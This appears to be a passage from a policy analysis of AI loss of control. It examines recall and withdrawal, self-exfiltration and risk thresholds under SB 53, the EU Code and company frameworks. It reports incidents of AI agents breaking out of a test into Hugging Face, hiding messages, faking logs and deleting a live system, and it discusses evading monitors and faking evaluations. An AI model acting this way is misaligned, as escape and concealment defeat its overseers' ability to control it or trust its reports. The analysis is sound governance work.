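Even this simplest kind of recall was imprecise. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. A developer can cut off one group of users only if it has already collected the information that identifies them. Without records of customer data, a developer may also not know which effects to reverse. Anthropic had made 30-day retention of this data a condition of using Fable, to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

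The episode is weak evidence about loss of control, because the worry was misuse and the model did nothing to resist. It does show that a developer can switch off a widely used model at short notice if the developer knows about the problem and the weights are still on machines that it or its partners run. Anthropic's customers could also switch to its older models. If hospitals or payment networks had depended on Fable alone, the same order would have been much harder to carry out.

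### When somebody else has the weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Taking down the official download page has no effect on existing copies. Some companies would delete their copies if asked, but the developer often can't require them to, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable.

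If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can still end access to its own service, but that cuts off its customers and leaves the thief's copy running. The police might seize the thief's computers, but nobody could prove that there were no other copies. Encryption is the best protection because a thief who takes an encrypted file without the key cannot run the model.

If a model copies out its own weights, there is no thief to arrest or bargain with, and the copy may try to hide. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and open-source intelligence to study how outsiders might detect such a model. They judged in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and then acquire resources independently, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly.

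An agent can also break out of its test environment without copying its weights elsewhere. All of its reasoning still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can stop it by ending its access, although any programs it has installed elsewhere may keep running. Bollinger and colleagues expect this kind of escape to become more important relative to stealing the weights, as more of a model's capability comes from the computing it uses while running.

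| Case | Ending access | Retrieving copies | Reversing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes, if the developer knows that it needs to | Nothing to retrieve | Depends on the harm; the developer's records help |
| Open-weight model | Only on services the developer runs or can influence | No | Depends on the harm; the developer has no records of what the copies did |
| Stolen weights | Not for the thief, unless somebody finds the machines | Only if investigators find every copy | Depends on the harm; the records, if any, are the thief's |
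| Self-exfiltrated model | Only if the owner of the machines finds it and can switch it off | Only if investigators find every copy | Depends on the harm; there may be no records at all |

The last column varies less than the others because whether harm can be undone depends more on the kind of harm than on who holds the weights. An engineer can restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can make a published medical record private again, whether the model that leaked it was hosted or stolen.

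### Is loss of control beyond recall by definition?

One reason to concentrate on the duties before release is that correcting a harmful model afterwards requires somebody who can stop it. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so once control is lost, nobody can make the correction. Bollinger and colleagues raise a related problem for regulation that is revised in light of experience after release. This approach depends on having a chance to apply the lesson, but loss of control "may not be reversible".

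The argument is too broad as it stands, because the Code's definition of loss of control covers the loss of any one of these abilities. A company that can no longer retrain a model but can still shut it down has lost control under the Code, yet still has a remedy. The conclusion follows only when the company can no longer shut the model down.

The word "reliably" also matters because it covers an off switch that fails only one time in ten. If the failures are independent, three attempts will all fail only one time in a thousand, and the operator can keep trying. But if the switch fails because the model has found a way to block it, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. The failure rate alone doesn't show which is happening, so a tester has to find out why the switch failed.

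Another objection is that people can lose control partly or briefly and then regain it. The definition in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) allows for this, so an operator could lose control and regain it within a minute. An agent is out of control if, at some time t, it takes an action aₜ that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. In symbols, aₜ ∉ A(sₜ) and Δ(sₜ, aₜ) ≠ ∅, where sₜ is the state of the environment, A(sₜ) is the set of authorised actions and Δ is the resulting change.

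The experiments partly support the objection. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) summarises 1,800 runs in which the researchers varied the pressure to reach a goal, the state of the constraints and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents overstepped only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity they could act on, and the effect disappeared once the researchers restored the constraint. But the researchers could always restore it, so the results don't show what happens when an agent has taken that ability away. The definition also requires a change in the outside world, which restoring the constraint doesn't reverse.

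A better objection is that a model needs computers, and every computer has an owner who can unplug it. Bollinger and colleagues found that the reasoning of the most capable agents has to pass through a small number of cloud providers, which they consider the most reliable place to detect a runaway system. The largest models need expensive specialised chips, so an escaped copy of one couldn't run on a few home computers.

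However, an owner has to know which customer to cut off. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting a model as it replicates across infrastructure as hardly feasible from public sources, but highly feasible with regulatory access to data. The cloud companies that could see the traffic aren't the organisations now looking for these risks. Outsiders see even less when a model runs on local machines. Bollinger and colleagues also conclude that open-source methods alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The physical objection therefore establishes that somebody could stop the model, but not who would do so or when.

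People contained the known incidents of 2026, which is real evidence that recovery is possible. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar case from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. But these cases are a biased sample, because an escape that nobody noticed would not be among them. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim itself stopped the attack, and a water utility might not have done as well.

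The argument therefore holds fully only when a model is running on machines that nobody can both find and switch off. In other cases it supports the weaker conclusion that recovery depends on how quickly somebody notices, who owns the machines and whether the damage can be repaired. That is still a good reason for strict duties before release. A developer with the only copy of a model knows where it is running and can turn it off without asking anybody. Release usually makes it harder to locate the model, to turn it off, or both.

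### Degrees of permanence

If control can be regained in some cases and not in others, it helps to grade them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, did this using two scales. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard the event is to interrupt. The result is three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses.
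- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Persistence depends on whether the AI can be prevented from doing further harm and whether the harmful process it has already started can be interrupted. If a model helped to release an engineered virus, switching it off would prevent it from doing more harm but wouldn't stop the epidemic. Even interrupting the process doesn't reverse its effects. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up.

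The grades are useful, but the measurements behind them are a poor guide to permanence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and could estimate the cost of 12. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a scenario can't score high on one and low on the other. Their graph therefore can't represent an escaped copy that nobody can retrieve but that has done no damage, or a ruinous blackout that engineers end within an hour. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy. A developer deciding whether it could recover from a failure should estimate persistence separately.

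The 12 scenarios also differ greatly from what has happened so far. Four end in human extinction, and even the least damaging is far above the limit for a deviation, while all the publicly known incidents of 2026 appear to fall below it. Researchers have therefore described extreme cases in the most detail, but developers' practical experience of regaining control comes only from mild ones.

Definitions also differ on whether loss of control has to be permanent. Stix and colleagues note that the Code's definition doesn't imply permanence. The stricter definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, left it uncertain whether a very costly recovery would count as a "clear path" back to control. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), describes regaining control as something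 that can be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals. That wording seems to include cases where control can be regained at great expense. According to the summary, experts also disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

### What the two texts do with irreversibility

SB 53 does not mention irreversibility, recall or withdrawal. Its thresholds are based on deaths, serious injuries and dollars, so damage that engineers could repair in a week counts the same as permanent damage of equal value. The Legislature's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which also refers to size rather than permanence.

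SB 53 also imposes the same duties for hosted and open-weight models, even though only a hosted release can be reversed. The developer's framework has to cover the security of model weights only until they are released. It must also describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. A careful developer could commit there to keeping a working way to withdraw the model, but the law doesn't require it.

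Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code lists six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, including speed, the potential to set off chain reactions, and being "difficult or impossible to reverse". The last covers permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Signatories consider these characteristics when deciding which risks from a model are systemic. They must always assess loss of control, so irreversibility does not affect that decision for loss of control, even though permanence matters most for this risk. The Code also attaches no separate duty to irreversibility later in the process.

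Permanence can still matter indirectly under the Code. Signatories have to estimate the severity of harm, and it would be hard to defend an estimate that treated a permanent loss as no worse than a temporary one. They must also choose safeguards that suit how they plan to distribute the model. One of the Code's examples is withholding the weights at first, which means the developer can still end access.

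The word "irreversible" directly affects developers' duties only in the rules on incident reports. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires a report within two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, but within five for the self-exfiltration of weights. This order is odd, since engineers can usually restart a power grid but may never recover a copied model. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has rectified the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. A company could therefore treat a model's escape as resolved while the copy is still missing, if it has dealt with the remaining risk in some other way.

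Measure 4.2 comes closest to a duty to undo a release. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must take appropriate measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". How much that achieves depends on where the weights are:

- For a hosted model, withdrawal ends access. It leaves any harm already done in place, and it comes too late if the developer learns of the problem too late.
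- For an open-weight model, it slows the spread of new copies and does almost nothing about existing ones. Tightening the licence affects only people who respect licences.
- For a stolen or self-exfiltrated copy, it is empty. The copy was never on the market, so withdrawing the official model doesn't touch it.

The European Commission can order a recall too, but an order from Brussels would run into the same physical limits.

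Withdrawing an open-weight model could reduce oversight. The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the model is retired from the market, so this duty appears to lapse at withdrawal even though downloaded copies keep running. The separate duty to track serious incidents covers the model's entire lifecycle and should continue. The Code's security duties end earlier, when the weights become public, which makes sense because the weights are no longer secret.

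A signatory that relies on being able to withdraw a model as a safeguard should rehearse the withdrawal before release. Its staff need to know who can give the order, which cloud partners also run the model, how long a shutdown takes and what happens to agents in the middle of a task. Appendix 3.3 calls for more thorough testing of a safety measure the more the decision to accept the risk depends on it. The Code doesn't list an off switch among its examples of such measures, but a company whose case for release depends on one has good reason to test it too.

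## Setting risk thresholds for loss of control

A company that may be unable to withdraw a model after release has to decide beforehand how much capability is too much. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both require developers to write this down in advance as thresholds. A threshold written before the test results arrive is harder to adjust to suit a launch date than a judgement made afterwards.

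### What each instrument requires

Thresholds are one of the ten subjects that a framework under SB 53 must cover. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the clause, which refers to "defining and assessing thresholds" that a large developer uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a single threshold is enough. The clause doesn't require a number, a test or a reason. It would allow a developer to write that a model crosses the threshold when the company's safety committee concludes that the model could evade control, though that would be a poor threshold.

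The Code is much stricter. Under Measure 4.1, as Samwald and colleagues set it out, signatories must define risk tiers for loss of control that meet these conditions:

- The tiers describe what the model can do. A signatory may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk, but can't use them instead.
- The tiers are measurable.
- The model has not yet reached at least one of them.

A signatory must use tiers for loss of control, which is one of the four risks the Code names. For some other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The signatory must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that it is. The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so the signatory still chooses how much risk to take, but it has to defend that choice. The safety committee's threshold wouldn't meet the Code's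 requirements because nobody could measure it.

The scale must include a tier that the model hasn't reached, so once a model reaches the top tier, the signatory needs to add a higher one. Tiers written for an earlier generation of models therefore won't be enough for long.

Measure 1.1 also requires the framework to include a high-level description of the safeguards that the company would need at each tier. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but the company must state its assumptions.

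Suppose a signatory's tiers start at projects that would take an expert 8, 40 and 160 hours, and its best model can complete 10-hour projects. The model has reached the lowest tier, so the company must estimate when a later model will reach the 40-hour tier. If h is the current project length, H is the length at which the next tier starts and d is the time in which the length doubles, the wait is d × log₂(H/h). Going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings. If the project length the company's models can complete has doubled every three to seven months, the estimated wait is six to 14 months. The company would have to state its main assumption, that the trend continues.

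### From a feared outcome to a threshold

Neither instrument explains how to choose a threshold. Developers mostly work backwards from the harm. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

A company might worry that a coding agent will copy out its own weights. To do so, the agent might have to work out which of its actions the company logs, write code that gets past a reviewer, and move a very large file without setting off an alarm. If it lacks even one of these abilities, it can't copy the weights this way, so the company can set its threshold at whichever ability it measures most reliably. But the threshold covers only the paths somebody thought of. An agent that persuaded an employee to copy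 the file wouldn't need to get past the reviewer.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a similar method, but for loss of control it treats the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome to prevent, rather than following each path to its final harm. Meta reasons that many of the final harms may not be reasonably foreseeable. It concentrates on two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. This is a sensible way to design tests, but it is an awkward fit with SB 53, which covers only foreseeable risks.

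### OpenAI's three tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both regimes (OpenAI, 2026). The document is the framework that California law requires and, in the EU, the public summary of a fuller one. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with SB 53's categories of evading control and committing crimes without human supervision.

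OpenAI's description of severe harm refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so it may not mean to exclude injuries.

The tiers for loss of control combine a model's general ability with its ability to hide what it is doing. One form of monitoring they mention is reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

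| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers elicit it; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
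| 3 | Surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect evasion of human control or rule it out |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and warns that they may change substantially, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. This exception is hard to apply because none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement.

In this document, OpenAI promises to match its safeguards to a model's capability and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it doesn't specify which safeguards apply at each tier. It also doesn't estimate when a model will reach the next tier. Measure 1.1 requires both the safeguards for each tier and the estimate. The omissions don't prove a breach, because the fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include this information. The general promises are probably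 enough for SB 53.

These are the tiers as OpenAI published them in May. Anyone relying on the wording should first check the company's changelog for a later edition.

### Trying to place a model

The models behind the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 are a good test of the scheme because outsiders know more about how they behave than about how most OpenAI models do.

Tier 2 looks right on ability. Breaking out of the test and into another company is expert work, and tier 2 allows for "relative strengths and weaknesses" in other fields. But the attack lasted hours, so an evaluator who thinks "sustained" means weeks of varied project work could defend tier 1.

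Concealment is harder to judge. The agents' secret messages and faked logs seem to go beyond tier 1, unless something in the test prompted them to deceive. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection *reliably*, and one episode can't show how often it would succeed. The evidence is also mixed, since Hugging Face caught the agents days before OpenAI did. Because the outside investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, it isn't clear which monitors, if any, the agents got past.

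There is even a case for tier 3. Its test for concealment is whether monitoring can detect evasion or rule it out, and OpenAI's monitoring apparently did neither for several days. On that reading, the tier would depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. A company with bad monitors could put a mediocre model in the top tier for concealment, then move it down by buying better monitors.

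The scheme also has no rule for a model that is strong in one column and weak in the other, such as one with high ability but little skill at concealment. Three levels of ability and three of concealment make nine combinations, and the tiers describe only three of them.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. If the model is in tier 2, tier 3 meets this requirement. If it is in tier 3, OpenAI needs to add a fourth. The framework does not assign any model to a tier.

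More precise wording would settle much of this. For example, a model could count as reaching tier 2 for concealment if it completes a forbidden side task undetected in at least 20 of 100 runs, using a monitor that wrongly flags at most one in 100 honest runs. The company could add that the higher of the two levels decides the tier. Experts would still argue about the figure of 20, but two evaluators with the same results would assign the same tier.

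Other companies have had trouble applying their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, because the company could do the extra work without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

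### METR's example tiers

METR wrote its example framework from an imaginary developer's point of view, mainly to show what a document that follows the Code could look like. METR doesn't recommend the contents and says it does not believe they reduce risks to acceptable levels. The example is still useful for comparison because it ties safeguards to each tier and attaches numbers to some of them.

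METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has two tiers for loss of control. The tier for AI research applies if a model can complete realistic machine-learning projects of a certain length with 50 per cent reliability, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. METR measures that length by the time a human expert would need, and it raised the threshold from eight hours in August 2025 to 40 hours by November.

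The safeguards became stricter at the same time. In August, a company needed security that could stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights, which is level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In November, it needed the next level, SL4, before development began. A model that could manage 20-hour projects would have triggered SL3 under the August text, but this part of the tier would not have applied to it under the November text. The fivefold increase within about three months shows how quickly a developer can change a threshold it wrote itself.

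The sabotage tier applies to a model that could undermine safety-critical work inside an AI company, for instance by disabling monitoring, planting hidden objectives in a successor or helping its own weights to escape. The August version listed these outcomes but gave no way to measure whether a model could cause them. The November version added several triggers, any one of which is enough:

- The model completes software tasks of more than eight expert hours with 80 per cent reliability, after help with the background if necessary.
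- Its performance improves much further than that of August 2025 systems when it has more computing to use.
- New designs make its reasoning hard to monitor or make copies better at coordinating.
- Its written reasoning shows signs of hidden messages, or its training rewarded hiding information there.
- It has extreme abilities in a relevant field, such as hacking or persuasion.
- Task length no longer predicts how well models act on their own.

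Under the last trigger, a model counts as having reached the tier if the main measurement stops working. This is unusual and sensible, because the developer can't then use a failed measurement as evidence that the model is below the tier. Several of the other triggers remain vague, and people would argue over "much further" and "extreme" just as they would over OpenAI's "reliably".

The task lengths in the two tiers, eight hours and 40 hours, use different standards of reliability. The first is the longest task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, and the second is the longest it completes half the time. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a task length means very little without a success rate. If a model's 80 per cent task length is a fifth of its 50 per cent task length, the two figures describe roughly the same model.

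### Other companies' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The thresholds differ widely in what they measure and what happens when a model reaches them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, is voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in its own sense. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which is the document to check for a breach of Californian law. The xAI entry below comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an outside assessment from November 2025, and xAI may have changed its policy since.

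| Developer and threshold | What it measures | Where the threshold lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | How much people rely on the model, its access to sensitive assets, and its capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe becomes plausible | Public Risk Reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
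| Anthropic: automated research | Ability to replace research staff; pace of AI progress | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Logging of all critical development work, security research, alignment assessments and external review |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Ability to understand its deployment and get round basic oversight | Without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model significantly undermines human control | Periodic assessments of misalignment risk; more safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable |
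| Google: machine-learning research | Effect on the pace of AI development; ability to replace research teams | Progress has accelerated substantially, or the model can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | An evidence-backed safety argument before external or high-risk internal use; stronger security for the weights |
| Meta: loss of control | Autonomous work, adapting to tests, evading monitors | Checkpoints such as software tasks of two hours or more, then harder and more realistic tests | High risk: release only if safeguards reduce it to moderate. Critical risk: development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
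| xAI: loss of control | A quantitative measure | A number with no link to a particular threat | No specified safeguard |

Thresholds that sound alike can require very different amounts of progress. METR's research tier and Anthropic's both refer to doubling, but METR means doubling the speed of researchers, while Anthropic means doubling the rate at which AI improves. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If researchers worked twice as fast and algorithmic efficiency therefore grew ninefold, while the supply of computing still only tripled, the combined gain would be 27-fold. That equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate, so METR's tier would apply well before Anthropic's.

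A different problem with Google's threshold for acceleration is that it applies only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has already sped up. By then the company has been running the model for some time without the safeguards meant for that level. Google partly makes up for this by setting alert thresholds slightly earlier to give itself time to prepare. Anthropic's wording is better because it also covers acceleration that the company expects.

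Meta's checkpoints are the easiest to test, though two hours is a low bar for a leading model in late 2026, and passing a checkpoint only leads to more tests. Meta defines progress as accelerating when, within an 18-month period, models master at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's publication. But Meta has not yet set thresholds for some of the most obvious dangers, such as a model copying out its weights or acquiring its own computing power, which it lists as emerging threats that need more research. Its definition of loss of control is also narrower than the Code's, because it covers only situations where people can't feasibly regain control.

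The last column of the table matters most because a threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what the developer does. Anthropic's policy used to be firmer on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for misaligned AI, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. The company argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, companies with weaker protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but under the new policy crossing a threshold no longer automatically requires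 Anthropic to pause.

### Capability, tendency or access

The Code bases its tiers on capability because capability limits what a model can do, whatever its tendencies. For example, a model that can't hide from its monitors won't do so. Tendencies are harder to test for, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

Capability alone becomes a less useful basis for risk tiers as models improve. If every leading model can complete long projects and deceive a monitor, a tier based on those abilities no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. A company then needs to know whether a model is inclined to use them. Google sets the tier by capability and considers tendencies afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can accept the risk from a model at the stealth level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous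 tendencies.

Meta gives thresholds that it describes as illustrative. Once a model has reached certain checkpoints, it should score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score is the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass, which is a very generous limit for a system that a company might trust with its own code.

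Meta's approach is also circular, because the honesty score starts to count at about the point where a model may be able to fake it. One checkpoint is the ability to carry out a malicious task alongside an ordinary one with no visible sign of misconduct, and another is the ability to selectively change its performance during an evaluation. A good score would be reassuring only with independent evidence that the model didn't know it was being tested.

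Developers could also measure the model's surroundings. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a company's internal code. It notes that most frameworks concentrate instead on misalignment in the model itself, such as deception and scheming. Under the paper's approach, the same model could be safe with read-only access to one project and dangerous with permission to alter the company's security software.

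Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings is the only one in the table that includes reliance and access from the start. This reflects how harm would happen, and it lets a company lower the risk by removing permissions. However, access can change within hours, long after testing has ended. Under the Code, access can't replace capability as the basis of a tier, but a signatory can add it as one of the "other suitable metrics".

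### One tier or several

A single threshold is easy to understand and leaves little room for argument about which rules apply. But it also makes every safeguard take effect at once, so a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is just below the threshold. Lower tiers spread the safeguards across smaller steps. They also give developers warning while there is still time to build the next tier's safeguards, which may take longer than training the next model.

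In April 2026, Google added a lower risk level, with lighter measures, for risks that are significant but not severe. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research. METR points out that several tiers may also be necessary because one danger can arise in different ways. For example, a model that speeds up research needs different tests from one that sabotages it.

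Adding risk tiers helps only if each tier changes what the company does. OpenAI has more tiers for loss of control than xAI appears to have, but a reader can't tell from either policy which safeguard a worse result would trigger.

### Who should write the scale

Letting companies write their own thresholds avoids setting a limit too early. If a law had set an official limit of eight expert hours in August 2025, the limit might have been out of date before it took effect. Companies also still disagree about what to measure.

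However, risk scales that companies write themselves are hard to compare, and they let each company decide when its own work becomes dangerous. Their quality also varies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last even though it has signed the Code. The grades cover much more than thresholds, but they are a reason not to assume that a signatory's scale is good.

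*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would have the government set hazard levels, including levels for loss of control. This would stop a company from raising a threshold because its next model was about to cross it. Officials would have to keep the levels up to date, and they would need enough access and expertise to check a company's claim that its model belongs at a lower level.

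Some developers also want outside judgement, though not necessarily fixed levels. Anthropic argues that third parties should decide which companies have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. It thinks nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google notes that some safeguards have much less value for society if only one company adopts them. The argument may still be right even though both companies have a commercial interest in binding their rivals.

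The grades that Stix and colleagues proposed (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control) could help regulators agree on which outcomes to prevent. But the grades classify events by severity and duration, while a developer has to classify a model before any event has happened. To use them as a common scale, someone would still have to work out what a model must be able to do to cause each outcome.

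Common measurements would be easier to agree on than common limits. Developers could all report the longest tasks their models complete at 50 and 80 per cent reliability, and how often a standard monitor misses a hidden task, while keeping their own thresholds for now. Regulators could then see whether one company's tier 2 is equivalent to another's tier 1. The test tasks would have to stay secret, or companies would train their models on them. Meta already keeps certain evaluations away from its training teams for this reason.

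A common scale wouldn't remove the need for judgement when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic had difficulty establishing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, and it would have had the same difficulty if a government had written the threshold.

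## Managing the risk while the model is used only inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. A check at release comes too late if the model has already evaded control during training, in a test or while doing the company's own work. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Why internal use carries its own risks

Internal use can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026. Anthropic let its staff use several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and use grew over time. Pistillo also cites a METR report on early 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

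A model used by its own developer may also have access that few customers could give it. To help with AI research, it may need the company's source code, a lot of computing power and information about the systems that monitor it.

The internal use that causes most concern is building the next model. Pistillo summarises the worry as a chain of events in which AI systems take over more of the work of training their successors, capabilities grow very quickly, and people can no longer understand, audit or control the result. A modest version of the first step already exists. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made the training of its own underlying language models more efficient.

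Internal use is the safest stage as long as the developer notices any problem, because the developer has the only copy of the model and can switch it off. But switching a model off doesn't undo its work. If an agent has spent ten weeks editing the company's monitoring software, engineers have to check all of those edits before they can trust the monitoring again.

### SB 53: rules in the framework, summaries to the state

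SB 53's specific duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers. In the text that AGORA reproduces, these developers' frameworks must cover the review they conduct before using a model "extensively internally", the risks of internal use (including the risk that a model circumvents oversight), and the protection of unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties".

The statute doesn't define "extensively". The number of employees using the model is a poor measure, because a single agent with permission to change security software could be more dangerous than a thousand employees who use a chatbot to draft emails. A good framework would also consider the model's permissions and how long it works without supervision. The duty to assess and manage catastrophic risk isn't limited to extensive use, so it also applies to a small pilot.

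It is unclear whether a model can be an "internal party", since lawyers normally use "party" for people and organisations. A developer still shouldn't leave self-exfiltration out of its framework, because a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems would almost certainly be circumventing oversight, which the framework has to cover anyway.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". The statute doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule. It also doesn't set a minimum length for the summary or a minimum number of assessments. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to these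 summaries, so a developer that describes a worrying result as reassuring risks breaking the law.

The public will not see these summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but the statute doesn't require one on internal-use summaries. The statute also allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

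Some secrecy is justified, because a candid summary might describe a weakness in the company's monitoring that would help someone steal the weights. But secrecy removes the pressure from customers, journalists and rivals that encourages developers to write better frameworks. The office therefore needs staff who can recognise a weak assessment. An anonymised annual report on internal use, like the one on incidents, would give the public some of this information at little risk.

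A more serious gap comes from the revenue threshold. Suppose a company has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing and has no affiliates with large revenues. Investment isn't revenue, so the company isn't a large frontier developer, however much computing it uses. It could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without having to write a framework or submit any summaries. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report until it released the model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

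This kind of company is the most likely to keep its best model to itself. The Department of Technology could propose a remedy in its annual recommendations, since its role under the statute includes considering whether the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced" companies. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could happen entirely inside a company.

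### The Code: evaluations during development

The Code's duties start well before anyone uses the model. Signatories must assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities. They also count later versions by the same developer as the same model.

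Signatories do this partly through what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full testing before release. They run these evaluations at trigger points, which they must describe and justify in their frameworks. As Samwald and colleagues set out, a trigger point can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing the model uses while running, or its "affordances", such as the tools it can use.

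Suppose a company evaluates its model at 10^25 operations and at every doubling after that. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would include five evaluations, the last at 1.6 × 10^26. But evaluations triggered only by training compute stop when training ends, while employees keep finding new uses for the model. A better plan would add an evaluation before the first staff use and another whenever an agent gains an important permission. If the results are worrying, the signatory must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

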